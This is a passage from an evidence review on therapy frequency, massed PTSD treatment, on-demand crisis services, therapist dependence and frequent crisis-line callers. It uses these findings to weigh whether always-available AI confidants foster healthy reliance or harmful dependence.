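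The weakness is that people were randomly assigned to therapy within each trial, but trials were not randomly assigned to offer one or two sessions a week. For example, the trials with two weekly sessions might mostly have compared therapy with a waiting list, while those with one session mostly compared it with ordinary care. Therapy looks better against a waiting list because people on one receive little help, so the slope would then be positive even if frequency made no difference.

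Cuijpers, Huibers and colleagues (2013), in *How much psychotherapy is needed to treat depression?*, applied the method to 70 studies with 5,403 patients. Having two sessions a week instead of one was associated with an effect size 0.45 larger, with the total number of sessions held constant. The number of sessions was only weakly associated with outcome, and this association disappeared after adjustment for other features of the studies. Total contact time was not significantly associated with outcome. The Dutch team used this 0.45 figure to decide how many patients to recruit.

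Marketa Ciharova and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 with 176 studies and 15,158 participants. Having two sessions a week instead of one was associated with an effect size 0.596 larger. Each extra week of treatment was associated with an effect size 0.014 smaller, or 0.14 smaller for a course ten weeks longer. They found no relation between outcome and either the number of sessions or total contact time. When they adjusted for study characteristics, the associations with frequency and duration were no longer statistically significant.

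With more than twice as many studies, the raw link with frequency grew, but the adjusted link became too uncertain to rely on. Frequency may still matter, because adjusting for several characteristics at once also makes an estimate less precise. Ciharova told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the studies varied in quality and sometimes left out information the analysis needed, and that a large, high-quality randomised trial should settle the question. The Dutch trial comes closest so far, and it supports a temporary benefit.

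The lack of a relation between total contact and outcome counts against reading Howard's dose-response curve as the effect of the sessions themselves. In trials, longer courses of therapy for depression do not reliably produce larger effects than shorter ones. Chronic depression may be an exception. The Mental Elf, the National Elf Service's blog, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which more sessions were clearly associated with more improvement.

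### Ten sessions in two weeks or eight

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) allows a sharper test of spacing, because some clinics treat it with daily sessions. In prolonged exposure therapy, patients go over the memory of a trauma in detail and approach harmless reminders that they have been avoiding. Foa, McLean and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Prolonged Exposure Therapy Delivered Over 2 Weeks vs 8 Weeks*, randomly assigned 370 US military personnel who had returned from Iraq or Afghanistan to four conditions:

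- massed exposure, with ten sessions in two weeks
- spaced exposure, with ten sessions over eight weeks
- present-centred therapy, with ten sessions over eight weeks about current daily problems and no work on the trauma
- a phone call from a therapist once a week for four weeks

The researchers used a *non-inferiority test* to check whether massed exposure was worse than spaced exposure by more than a margin chosen in advance, 2.3 points on an interview scored from 0 to 51. Twelve weeks after treatment, the average score had fallen from about 25.5 to 18.9 in the massed group and 18.3 in the spaced group. The researchers could be 95% confident that massed therapy was worse by no more than 2.05 points, which was within the margin. Two weeks after treatment, the limit had been 2.29 points, only just within the margin.

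Other results make this harder to interpret. Massed exposure beat the phone calls by 3.7 points, but spaced exposure did no better than present-centred therapy, which involved no exposure. The two exposure schedules may have had similar results partly because, for these patients, exposure added little to ten meetings with a therapist. In that case, the trial would show that meetings can be packed together, but would be weaker evidence on whether people can absorb demanding therapeutic work quickly. Only 59% of the participants completed the study.

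*Effect of massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy on PTSD* reports a second trial with a similar result. Researchers randomly assigned 138 military personnel and veterans at 12 Australian clinics to two weeks of exposure therapy or the standard ten. At twelve weeks, the massed group had done 0.94 points worse on an interview scored from 0 to 80. The confidence interval ran from 4.19 points better to 6.07 points worse, within the non-inferiority margin of 7 points. About 54% of each group no longer had PTSD. *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel* reports that the massed schedule was still non-inferior a year after treatment began. However, a 7-point margin is wide, so the massed schedule could still be modestly worse.

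*The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* (Juul et al., 2023) includes a smaller trial from 2014 that compressed treatment further. It compared seven days of intensive cognitive therapy for PTSD with weekly sessions over three months. Symptoms fell faster on the intensive schedule and ended at a similar level. Average quality of life was higher after weekly therapy (62.9) than after the intensive week (52.7), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). With about 30 people in each group, this is only weak evidence, but Lipson would predict such a difference, and it would be worth checking in a larger trial.

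### Why fewer people leave compressed courses

In all three trials with comparable figures, patients were more likely to stay in treatment when sessions were closer together. Peterson, Blount and colleagues (2023) give the rates for Foa's trial in *Massed vs Intensive Outpatient Prolonged Exposure for Combat-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

| Trial | Schedules compared | Dropout, closer sessions | Dropout, wider spacing |
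|---|---|---|---|
| Bruijniks and colleagues | Twice or once a week | 17% | 31% |
| Foa and colleagues | 2 or 8 weeks | 14% | 25% |
| *Effect of massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy on PTSD* | 2 or 10 weeks | 5% | 17% |

Part of the explanation may be that a two-week course leaves less time for a posting, a house move or a crisis at work to interrupt it. Exposure therapy is also frightening, and avoidance is a symptom of PTSD, so patients with six days between sessions may use that time to decide not to return.

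Two 2026 reviews suggest that the pattern depends on the treatment. Leithner, Schreyer and colleagues combined 73 randomised trials with 5,696 participants in *The role of dosage and intensity in trauma-focused treatments* (2026) and found that highly intensive treatments had higher completion rates. In their summary of earlier research, they write that several sessions a week mostly reduce PTSD symptoms about as much as one session a week.

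*Pacing in posttraumatic stress disorder therapy* (Horton, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly with more frequent treatment across 84 treatment groups from 66 US trials and found no overall effect on completion. More frequent sessions raised the predicted probability of completing prolonged exposure by about 19%, but made no detectable difference for cognitive processing therapy, which works mainly on beliefs about the trauma. This fits the idea that short gaps between sessions help people get through something they would rather avoid. The comparison is rough, though, because completion meant attending every session in only about a third of the treatment groups.

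Low dropout is good in a ten-session course, since patients have to attend the treatment to benefit from it. It is ambiguous for an AI confidant with no final session, because a user who keeps coming back may be benefiting or may have become dependent.

### More therapy in the same day

The trials of massed therapy varied the number of days between sessions but not the amount of therapy in a day. Peterson and colleagues tested the daily amount with 234 military personnel and veterans, who all had 15 daily 90-minute exposure sessions over three weeks. Half had only these sessions, and the other half attended a full-day programme with eight additions. The additions included homework at the clinic, two feedback sessions a day, work with several therapists and a session with someone close to the patient, according to *Differential Effects of Hazardous Drinking on Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder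 Outcomes*.

One month after treatment, scores on an 80-point interview had fallen by about 14 points in both groups. Over the next five months, the full-day patients kept their gains, while the others lost 3.2 points of theirs. The difference between the changes was 4.4 points (confidence interval 0.9 to 8.0). The groups did not differ significantly on questionnaires the patients completed themselves, and at six months just over half of each group no longer had PTSD.

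On one measure, the full-day patients held on to their progress better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people needed long stretches alone to digest therapy. But the programme changed much more than the number of hours. The full-day patients also did their homework at the clinic, with staff nearby. Lipson wants patients to do this kind of practice between sessions, so the results could suggest that he is right about its value but wrong that patients need to do it alone.

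The trial can't show whether daily sessions caused the other group to lose some of its improvement, because every patient came daily. In Foa's trial, both the massed and the spaced groups lost less than a point of their improvement between two and twelve weeks after treatment.

### Whether change needs a gap

These trials make it unlikely that people generally need most of a week between sessions. Patients with much shorter gaps improved about as much as those with longer ones, sometimes sooner, and were still doing about as well in the two trials that followed them for a year or more. Bruijniks and colleagues note that studies of anxiety have also found equal or better long-term results with more frequent sessions.

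The trials don't rule out a weaker version of Lipson's claim, that people need some time between sessions to try things out but a day is enough. Even on a daily schedule, patients go home, sleep and return to ordinary life before the next session. None of the trials removed that interval, so none shows that people can do without it. Some people may also do better with longer gaps, which average results would not show. The Dutch team found patient characteristics that predicted who would do better on which schedule, but only in the same 200 people, and they say others need to test the predictions elsewhere.

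*Cost-effectiveness of massed versus spaced trauma-focused treatment as first-line treatment* sets out the plan for a trial comparing the two schedules in adults who have been through several traumas, which should add to the evidence on spacing. These patients often need longer treatment, so a compressed course is more demanding for them.

### How much therapy is enough

The shortest interventions are designed to last a single session. In 2025, Jessica Schleider and colleagues published an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) covering 415 trials of them. The average effect was an SMD of −0.25, where the minus sign means fewer problems than in the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who had the single session would do better than the comparison average. That is a small benefit, but it takes only one session. The trials don't show that one session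 is as good as ten, because the comparison groups were not receiving longer therapy.

Few trials directly compare shorter with longer therapy. Juul and colleagues found 19, and these differed so much that the researchers could carry out only two of their planned meta-analyses. One combined four trials of CBT for anxiety disorders and gave a difference of 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.63, which is wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either length. Among the trials they considered individually, one found no difference between 20 weeks and three years of psychodynamic therapy, which explores recurring emotional patterns, while another found that booster sessions improved the results of an online CBT course.

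The review also counts Foa's two-week and eight-week schedules as shorter and longer therapy, although both had ten sessions. Its "shorter" category therefore mixes less therapy with the same amount of therapy delivered faster. The review's result was inconclusive, so it doesn't show how much total contact people need.

Shortening exposure therapy sessions from 90 to 60 minutes, which cuts contact by a third for the same number of sessions, seems to do little harm. In a trial of 37 patients that Juul and colleagues include, average PTSD scores were 13.3 after 60-minute sessions and 12.2 after 90-minute ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CDMRP's *Prolonged Exposure Therapy for PTSD* (2023), from a US military medical research programme, also describes 60-minute sessions as equally effective.

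*Dose-response relationship in cognitive behavioral therapy for depression*, a 2024 meta-regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines, finds that symptoms tend to ease most in the early stages of CBT. The researchers see this as an argument for short courses if the aim is symptom relief, but they note that there is little evidence on how long the effects last or on changes beyond symptoms. Lipson is mainly interested in those wider changes, such as how people handle uncertainty and relationships, so evidence that short courses relieve depression would not fully answer him.

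Session counts can be misleading. When Leithner and colleagues combined PTSD trials, treatments with more trauma-focused sessions had weaker effects, while treatments in which patients completed more sessions had stronger ones. Both patterns could appear even if extra sessions had no effect because, as in clinic records, harder cases may get longer courses and patients who are benefiting may be more willing to attend.

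Effects were larger when the number of sessions depended on the patient's needs. In one trial of cognitive processing therapy that Leithner and colleagues cite, 58% of participants reached the agreed level of recovery before session 12, and 8% did so at session 12. The remaining 34% needed between 12 and 18 sessions, so a fixed limit of 12 would have ended their therapy shortly before they reached that level. This is consistent with Stulz and colleagues' advice to base the length of therapy on measured progress.

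Like therapy in trials with flexible lengths, unlimited access to an AI confidant has no fixed number of sessions. But patients in those trials stopped when they met a standard for recovery or when they and their therapist agreed they were ready, and a general assistant usually has no such standard.

### From scheduled courses to contact at will

The trials of frequency and spacing compressed structured, time-limited courses of therapy, and patients could not reach a therapist whenever they wanted. The most intensive schedule was a full day at a clinic, five days a week for three weeks, and those patients still went home afterwards. The twelve-minute gaps between Ben's conversations are far shorter than any gap these trials tested between treatment days. But the results are a reason not to worry about Ana merely because she might start talking to an AI every other day instead of every Sunday.

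Scheduled therapy and an on-demand app also differ in what prompts contact. A patient with a Tuesday appointment goes whether she feels calm or desperate. A person who opens an app because he feels anxious gets relief as a direct result, and Lipson blames this sequence for reassurance-seeking. Frequent appointments don't reproduce it, because the patient's anxiety doesn't bring the next session any closer. On-demand soothing could therefore be a problem even if twice-weekly therapy were entirely harmless.

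What happens during the contact may matter as much as how often it happens. In exposure therapy, people practise staying with a frightening memory or situation. An AI that answers the same worry about an email for the fourth time gives the person a way to escape the discomfort. Evidence that people can tolerate daily exposure therefore doesn't show that daily reassurance is tolerable too. That evidence would be more relevant to an AI that ran a planned exercise, kept the user to it and stopped when it was done.

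The Dutch researchers also measured patients long after most had stopped seeing their therapist, which showed how they managed without one. An AI user may never stop. If someone feels well while still talking to an AI every night, their score cannot show how much of the improvement would last if they stopped.

Finally, the researchers screened the patients in these trials. The Dutch team excluded people at acute risk of suicide and those dependent on drugs or alcohol, and Peterson and colleagues excluded people whose mania, psychosis, substance use or suicidal thoughts might interfere with treatment. Trained staff also saw the participants regularly and could respond if they got worse. Anyone can use an AI confidant, including people these researchers would have excluded.

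## On-demand access to human professionals

A few mental health services let patients decide when contact happens. Someone who suddenly feels worse can get help without waiting for an appointment, as they could with an AI confidant. Many people who use these services are at high risk of suicide. Every service described here sets some limits, so the research shows how people use help that is available on request, but not what happens when that help is unlimited.

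### Telephone coaching in dialectical behaviour therapy

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for people who repeatedly harm themselves or attempt suicide. Many of them have borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. Patients learn skills in a weekly group and can phone their individual therapist between sessions for help using them.

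*Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* gives several reasons for the calls. Some patients find it hard to ask for help and have come to rely on self-harm to bring other people closer, so a phone call gives them a safer way to ask. Others learn a skill in the group but cannot use it during an argument at home. Therapists encourage patients to call before they harm themselves. The therapist then assesses the risk and coaches the patient through another way of dealing with the problem.

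In standard DBT, a patient who has harmed herself may not phone her therapist for the next 24 hours, unless the injury threatens her life. Scheduled appointments still go ahead. The rule is meant to avoid rewarding self-harm with extra attention, and by then it is too late for coaching to prevent the injury. Lipson uses the same theory of reinforcement to argue against constant availability, but Linehan used it to decide when help should be available.

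DBT has no standard quota of calls. Each therapist decides how late, how long and how often she is willing to talk, tells the patient these limits, and raises the matter in a session if the patient exceeds them. The limits exist partly to protect the therapist from exhaustion. An AI does not get tired, so any limit on its use would need a different justification, such as a benefit to the user.

*Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology*, a review of DBT delivered remotely, collects the few figures on how often patients call their therapists. In a study by Oliveira and Rizvi, therapists received an average of 2.55 calls a month, apparently from each patient. Limbrunner and colleagues studied adults with eating disorders, whose averages ranged from no calls to four a day. Their calls lasted 6 minutes on average and 30 at most. At 6 minutes each, 2.55 calls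 would take about 15 minutes a month. Ben spends about four times as long with an AI every Thursday night, in six ten-minute conversations.

The review found no randomised trials, or even before-and-after studies, of what the calls add to the rest of the treatment. In the most relevant study, by Chalker and colleagues, patients with more contact between sessions were more satisfied, more likely to stay in treatment and had larger falls in psychosocial problems. Overstepping the therapist's limits was not associated with better or worse results. These findings count against the idea that frequent contact generally undermines therapy. But patients chose how often to call, and the most committed may have called more.

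### Hospital admission that patients start themselves

Under self-referred or patient-controlled admission, a patient signs an agreement in advance that lets her admit herself to hospital for a few days without a doctor's approval. *A standardized crisis management model for self-harming and suicidal individuals* (Liljedahl, Helleman and colleagues, 2017) describes the Swedish version as a step for when risk is rising and a person's other efforts to stay safe are failing.

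*Effect of Brief Admission to Hospital by Self-referral for Individuals Who Self-harm* (Westling, Daukantaitė and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of this version with 125 adults in southern Sweden. All of them harmed themselves or were recurrently suicidal, and in the previous six months they had spent at least a week in hospital or made three or more emergency visits. All received their usual care, and about half could also admit themselves to hospital for up to three nights at a time, up to three times a month.

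During these stays, patients brought their own medication, saw no ward doctor and could talk with staff once or twice a day. Self-harm usually prolongs an ordinary admission, but under the agreement it ended the stay, and staff discussed with the patient what had gone wrong. As with the 24-hour rule in DBT, patients got help by asking early and could not get more of it by harming themselves.

| Average days in hospital | Six months before | First six months | Next six months |
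|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who could admit themselves, all days | 60.0 | 45.5 | 30.1 |
| Patients who could admit themselves, self-referred days only | 0 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| Patients with usual care, all days | 51.6 | 40.6 | 29.4 |

Hospital use fell by about half among patients who could admit themselves and by 43% among those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with hospital use falling anywhere from about 12 days per half-year faster to about 4 days slower among patients who could admit themselves. The groups also did not differ significantly in compulsory admission, emergency visits or self-harm. Patients who could admit themselves improved more in getting around outside the home, but this was one of six areas of daily functioning compared, so it may be a chance result.

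The self-referred days are relevant to Lipson's doubt that people with unlimited access would hold back. The agreement allowed up to about 54 nights in six months, but patients used an average of about 10 in the first six months and 6 in the next. A few patients could still have used their full allowance. As with the patients who turned down twice-weekly therapy, this restraint may not carry over to an AI that is always available.

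Westling and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that also compared patients with and without this right. In a Norwegian trial of 54 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, the 26 who could refer themselves had somewhat more admissions, but the groups did not differ significantly in days in hospital, outpatient contacts or coercion. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) matched patients across Denmark who had patient-controlled admission with similar patients who did not. The groups did not differ significantly in self-harm or compulsory measures, but the comparison patients used less inpatient care and less medication.

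The Danish result is the best evidence here that access might increase total use. But Thomsen and colleagues did not assign patients at random. People who expected more crises may have been more likely to sign an agreement, and matching can only account for differences that appear in the records.

Other summaries are more favourable. Smitmanis Lyle, Allenius and colleagues (2022), in *What are the effects of implementing patient-controlled admissions in inpatient care?*, write that earlier research found more admissions but fewer days in hospital and less involuntary care. These results may look better partly because many studies compare the same patients before and after they gain access, as Nyttingnes and Ruud (2020), in *When patients decide the admission*, did over four years in Norway. As in therapy records, people tend to enter at their worst, so their hospital use can drop even without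 the scheme. In the Swedish control group, it fell by 43%.

There is less evidence on younger patients. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* describes a study of adolescents who had attempted suicide, some of whom received a card that let them return to hospital on demand. Over the next year, 6% of those with the card and 12% of those without it attempted suicide again. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

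Overall, patients who could admit themselves did not use hospital excessively, but they did not clearly need less care either. The benefit may be in how having access makes patients feel. *Barriers and facilitators to feeling safe for inpatients* summarises interviews with 26 Danish patients, who described feeling safe, calm and in control of their own lives, but also mentioned feeling overlooked and uncertain.

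### How researchers measure dependence on a therapist

Researchers measure dependence on a therapist by asking patients about it. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, developed the Care Dependency Questionnaire from the answers of 742 Dutch outpatients. Its 18 statements, which patients rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (fully agree), cover three areas:

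- submissive dependency, such as needing the therapist's advice to make a decision
- need for contact, such as dreading the end of treatment
- lack of perceived alternatives, such as believing that only the therapist can help

The researchers dropped statements such as "My therapist really understands me" because these seemed to describe a healthy bond. But the questionnaire still includes an item about missing the therapist after treatment ends, as many people would after any good working relationship. A high score may therefore reflect healthy reliance rather than dependence. The average score was 4.18, close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

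Of the areas studied, lack of perceived alternatives was most closely related to whether patients saw themselves as dependent on treatment. Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that people in therapy may begin to undervalue help from friends and family, much as people in love tend to find other partners less attractive. If this happens with AI, relying on it could lead people to seek less help from those close to them. So far the evidence is weak, because patients who saw fewer alternatives reported only slightly less social support (a correlation of −0.12).

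Estimates of how many patients become dependent vary widely. In *Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy*, 1 of 197 outpatients felt addicted to their therapist because of the treatment, compared with 15 of 118 inpatients (12.7%). More intensive care may encourage dependence, but the inpatients also had more interpersonal difficulties. They answered nine months after treatment, while the outpatients answered almost four years after theirs and may have forgotten such feelings.

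In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, 10.4% of 653 people thought they had become dependent on their therapist and 11.3% on their treatment. Most of the 653 had responded to newspaper or radio coverage of the harms of therapy, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, avoided that problem by starting from a random sample of the German population. Among the 244 people they interviewed about their therapy, dependency on the therapist was uncommon, but those who reported it usually attributed it to the treatment.

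*Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* (Herzog, Häusler and colleagues, 2021) has the highest figure, with 45.2% of 52 people with chronic depression reporting dependence on their therapist after 12 weeks in hospital. Their treatment, CBASP, deliberately uses the relationship between therapist and patient. Therapists share their personal reactions to patients so that patients can learn how their behaviour affects others. The patients had two individual sessions and several group sessions a week. Many had long-standing problems with relationships, so their dependence may owe as much to their history as to the treatment.

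Some clinicians in *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* considered long treatment a major risk for dependence. Geurtzen and colleagues list round-the-clock help on demand among the causes of dependence that earlier writers suspected. Their study could not test either idea because they questioned each patient only once during treatment.

### Whether dependence predicts a poor outcome

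Among the Dutch outpatients, those with higher dependence scores had somewhat worse symptoms. The correlation was 0.21, so dependence accounted for only about 4% of the variation in symptoms. More dependent patients also reported a better working relationship with their therapist, which usually predicts a better outcome. Dependence could be harmful, or it could simply develop when a person in serious distress finds someone helpful.

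In *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021) used a questionnaire to measure dependence in 100 patients four times during an eight-week day programme for depression. Dependence fell by a moderate 0.6 standard deviations, and depression also eased. This fits the view that dependence is often an ordinary stage of treatment that patients grow out of as they recover.

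More dependent patients tended to be more depressed, but in the main analysis the link was statistically significant only for lack of perceived alternatives. Patients who scored one point higher on that seven-point scale scored about 0.4 points higher on a depression scale that runs to 27, a very small difference. The links were clearer when the researchers added 75 patients from an earlier group. But the analysis compared dependence and depression scores from the same period of treatment, so feeling worse may have made patients feel more dependent. Glanert and colleagues describe a separate study of students in clinical training, in which Geurtzen's team found no significant link between dependence and outcome.

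Herzog and colleagues found a stronger link. Patients who reported more dependence were less likely to have responded to treatment, according to clinicians' ratings six months after discharge and patients' own ratings at discharge. But the researchers asked about dependence 6 to 12 months after discharge, and people who were still depressed by then may have found decisions harder and blamed the therapy.

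These studies give little reason to treat feelings of dependence as harmful in themselves. A stronger warning sign would be dependence that stays high or grows while symptoms do not improve, especially if the person increasingly believes that nobody else can help.

### The dependency paradox

Attachment theory gives a reason why relying on someone could make a person more independent. The psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that adults, like children, explore more confidently when they have someone dependable to return to. The psychologist Brooke Feeney tested a version of this idea in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007). The paradox is that people whose partners accept their need for support become less dependent.

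Feeney ran two studies of couples. She collected reports from both partners and watched them together in the laboratory. In an experiment, she varied the help that people received from their partner during a task meant for one person. She also followed couples for six months to see how independently each person pursued goals. All of these methods supported the hypothesis. Reports alone could be misleading, because it is easier to accept the needs of a partner who seldom needs anything. The experiment and the follow-up make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

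The paradox could plausibly extend to an AI if it depends on confidence that help will be there. Someone who knows she could get an answer at three in the morning might feel able to try to get through the night without one. The Swedish patients who left most of their available hospital nights unused would fit this explanation, although they were relying on people.

Feeney's findings may not apply to an AI confidant, because they concern acceptance of dependence when a person needed support, such as a sensitive response to signs of distress. An AI that answers every message at the same length responds as readily when someone writes out of habit as when she needs support. A partner can also see how she copes the next day, encourage her to try alone, and has reasons of his own to want her to manage. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022), which Feeney co-authored,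 considers support for both independence and dependence. An AI might provide only support for dependence.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether the paradox holds for support from a machine. If it does, people who trust an AI to be available should attempt more on their own and turn to it less over the months. If they instead start consulting it before trying anything themselves, its availability is not giving them the independence that Feeney found in couples.

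## People who call crisis lines very often

Crisis lines have offered free or low-cost anonymous support by telephone for more than seventy years, and many are open at all hours. The Anglican priest Chad Varah opened the Samaritans in London in 1953, and the Methodist minister Alan Walker opened Lifeline in Sydney ten years later. They meant to give brief help in a crisis, but Varah soon noticed that most callers mainly needed someone to listen, as Middleton recounts in *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines* (2017). Some people called repeatedly, and researchers in Los Angeles were writing about them by 1965.

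A crisis line is closer to an AI confidant than weekly therapy is, because callers need no appointment or referral and can ring as often as they like. But they may have to queue, and Lifeline callers told Middleton that conversations usually had to end after about 30 minutes. Someone who rings back reaches whichever supporter is free and has to explain everything again.

### How few people make most of the calls

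The largest study of who calls crisis lines very often comes from Australia. In *Frequent callers to crisis helplines*, Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues (2015) analysed calls to Lifeline over the 18 months to May 2013, treating each phone number as one person. They defined a frequent caller as someone who averaged at least 20 calls per 30 days over any period of a week or more, so five calls in a single week were enough.

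| | Callers | Calls | Average calls per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent callers | 2,594 (2.6%) | 247,547 (60.1%) | 95.4 |
| Other callers | 95,580 (97.4%) | 164,178 (39.9%) | 1.7 |
| Everyone | 98,174 | 411,725 | 4.2 |

More than three-quarters of all callers rang only once. Frequent callers made between 5 and 3,259 calls each, and the person who made 3,259 averaged about six a day over the whole period. A few people like this raise the average for frequent callers to 95 calls, so most of them probably made fewer.

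The figures are approximate because the researchers had to leave out calls from blocked numbers, which made up 41% of the total, and because a shared phone in a hostel would look like one very frequent caller. Other services also define frequent callers differently. In *Literature Review on Frequent Callers*, written for the operator of New Zealand's Lifeline, Zeng (2025) found no standard definition and advised each service to set its own.

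A threshold based on the number of calls can also miss heavy use. Ben and Ana both spend more than four hours a month talking to an AI. Ben would count as a frequent caller in his first week because he has six conversations every Thursday night, but Ana never would, because she has one long conversation every Sunday. At Lifeline's average of about 21 minutes a call, 95 calls over the 18 months come to about 33 hours, or less than two hours a month.

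In *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024) followed 26,910 users of Open Up for a year after their first session. Open Up is a free 24-hour text service for people aged 11 to 35 in Hong Kong. The researchers grouped those who came back by their number of sessions, the number of days on which they made contact, and the time between their first and last contact.

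| Users of Open Up | Number of people | Average sessions in the year | Share of all sessions | High or crisis-level suicide risk at first session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | 17,624 | 1 | 23.7% | 6.1% |
| Episodic (a short burst of contact) | 6,002 | 3.4 | 27.7% | 7.6% |
| Intermittent (a few contacts over many months) | 3,214 | 7.9 | 34.1% | 8.6% |
| Persistent-intensive (contact nearly every week) | 70 | 153.7 | 14.5% | 17.1% |

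Of the 9,286 people who came back at least once, fewer than 1% became persistent-intensive users. On both services most people used very little of what was available, which is some evidence against Lipson's doubts about willpower. But they may not have needed willpower, since many had probably got what they wanted or decided the service was no use to them.

### Illness, isolation and suicide risk

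Lifeline's supporters identified suicide as a safety concern for 75% of frequent callers and 21% of other callers. They recorded mental health problems for 88% of frequent callers and 20% of others, and domestic violence for 29% of frequent callers and 4% of others.

These gaps are partly due to how callers were counted. Spittal and colleagues put a person in the suicide group if a supporter had raised the concern in any of their calls, so people who rang more often had more chances to be included. If every call had a 13% chance of raising the concern, someone who made 1.7 calls would have about a 21% chance of being in the group, which matches the figure for other callers. Someone who rang ten times would have a 75% chance. The Lifeline figures therefore can't show that frequent callers are more suicidal than other callers when they ring.

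The Hong Kong figures avoid this problem because Xu and colleagues compared everyone at their first session. Persistent-intensive users were nearly three times as likely as one-time users to be at high or crisis-level risk, but the 17.1% represents only 12 people. In *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, Mishara, Côté and Dargis (2022) conclude more cautiously that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers. That is enough to reject the old view among some helpline staff that frequent callers are merely bored or chatty.

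Many frequent callers are also ill and alone. Among Lifeline callers whose marital status was recorded, about half of frequent callers had never married, compared with about a quarter of the others. In a survey by Middleton, 55% of frequent callers were unable to work because of sickness or disability, compared with 19% of people who had called once. Over two-thirds of the frequent callers in that survey lived alone.

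Most people who call crisis lines very often already have other help. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) reports on 713 Australian patients with depressive symptoms, 16 of whom used a helpline at least once a week. Those 16 were more likely than the other patients to see psychologists and psychiatrists and to visit emergency departments, but they were less satisfied with their access to care. That group is small, but Middleton's interviews with 19 frequent callers found a similar pattern. Sixteen of the 19 had a general practitioner they saw often, and only two had no regular health professional.

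This complicates the argument that unlimited access mainly helps people who have no care, as do RAND's findings on young people who use chatbots. Heavy users may have regular appointments and still lack someone to talk to on a bad evening, or their appointments may not be helping.

### Why people keep calling

Middleton's survey covered 315 people who had just finished a call at one of two Lifeline centres in New South Wales in 2015. Sixty-nine said they had called at least 20 times in the past month. Of those, 86% said they regularly rang to talk about how they were feeling, compared with 24% of people who had rung once. The gap is hard to interpret because saying they "regularly" rang is close to saying they rang often.

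Frequent callers' other reasons for calling were similar to everyone else's. Having nobody else to talk to was a reason for 59% of frequent callers and 62% of one-time callers. Frequent callers may still be more isolated than others, but they were no more likely to give isolation as a reason for calling. 39% of frequent callers said they were in an immediate crisis, compared with 34% of one-time callers. Both crisis figures are probably too low, because supporters did not offer the survey to people they judged to be in immediate crisis.

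Middleton then interviewed 19 of the 69 and found three patterns of calling:

- *Reactive* callers (nine people) rang when something upset them. One rang up to five times a day in a bad environment and very little when away from it.
- *Support-seeking* callers (nine people, five of whom also described reactive calling) rang when they wanted emotional support. One described long periods of calling that ended when things were fine again.
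- *Habitual* callers (six people) rang as part of their daily routine, whatever was happening.

Middleton calls the last group dependent, and Pirkis and colleagues call it addicted. But a daily habit may be healthy reliance rather than dependence, and researchers can't distinguish the two by counting calls. The reactive callers' distress came before their calls, so frequent calling can be a result of distress rather than its cause.

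Some of the accounts resemble the reassurance-seeking that Lipson describes. One man said half an hour on the phone gave him a little space, and then he might wait two or three hours and ring again. He had told one supporter the same story "a hundred times over". A younger man started calling when he had suicidal thoughts, at first about once a month. Five years later he was calling three to five times a day and felt he could not get better without calling.

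The younger man's calls became more frequent over time, as Lipson would predict, although his troubles may also have grown. Another caller's more frequent calls may have been a sign of progress. She used to ring when she was already suicidal, until a supporter suggested that she call at the first warning signs. Therapists who offer DBT phone coaching give similar advice. A usage log would show more frequent calls in both cases.

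All 19 interviewees had agreed to give their contact details, and people who wanted to stay anonymous may call for different reasons. The interviews can show that these patterns exist, but not how common each one is.

### Whether open access encourages more calls

Pirkis and colleagues conclude from four Australian studies, including the Lifeline records and the interviews, that the way helplines work, particularly their anonymity and unlimited calls, reinforces frequent calling. The interviews suggest how this might happen. Callers valued being able to ring at any hour, and supporters told some of them to call back whenever they wanted. If a conversation went badly, a caller could hang up and try again, knowing a different person would probably answer.

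Callers also tell their story from the beginning to each new supporter. Reactive and support-seeking callers may find this frustrating, but Middleton suggests that it lets habitual callers keep going over painful events, which may prolong depression and anxiety. An AI would have the same weakness unless it remembered earlier conversations, in which case it could at least recognise a repeated story.

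This evidence doesn't show that people would call less, or feel better, if access were restricted, because the researchers did not compare Lifeline with a similar service that had limits. The callers explained why they liked Lifeline, and they may have liked it because it helped them. Nearly all of Lifeline's other callers had the same open access and did not become frequent callers, so access alone can't explain the habit. Open access may still matter for a small group who are already vulnerable.

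In the Hong Kong data, only 39% of persistent-intensive users first made contact through Open Up's anonymous web portal, compared with 86% of one-time users. The rest came through channels such as WhatsApp that reveal a phone number or an account. This difference may not count against the claim about anonymity, because Xu and colleagues identified portal users by their internet address, which can change when a person moves from home to school. A heavy user of the portal could therefore appear in the data as several light users.

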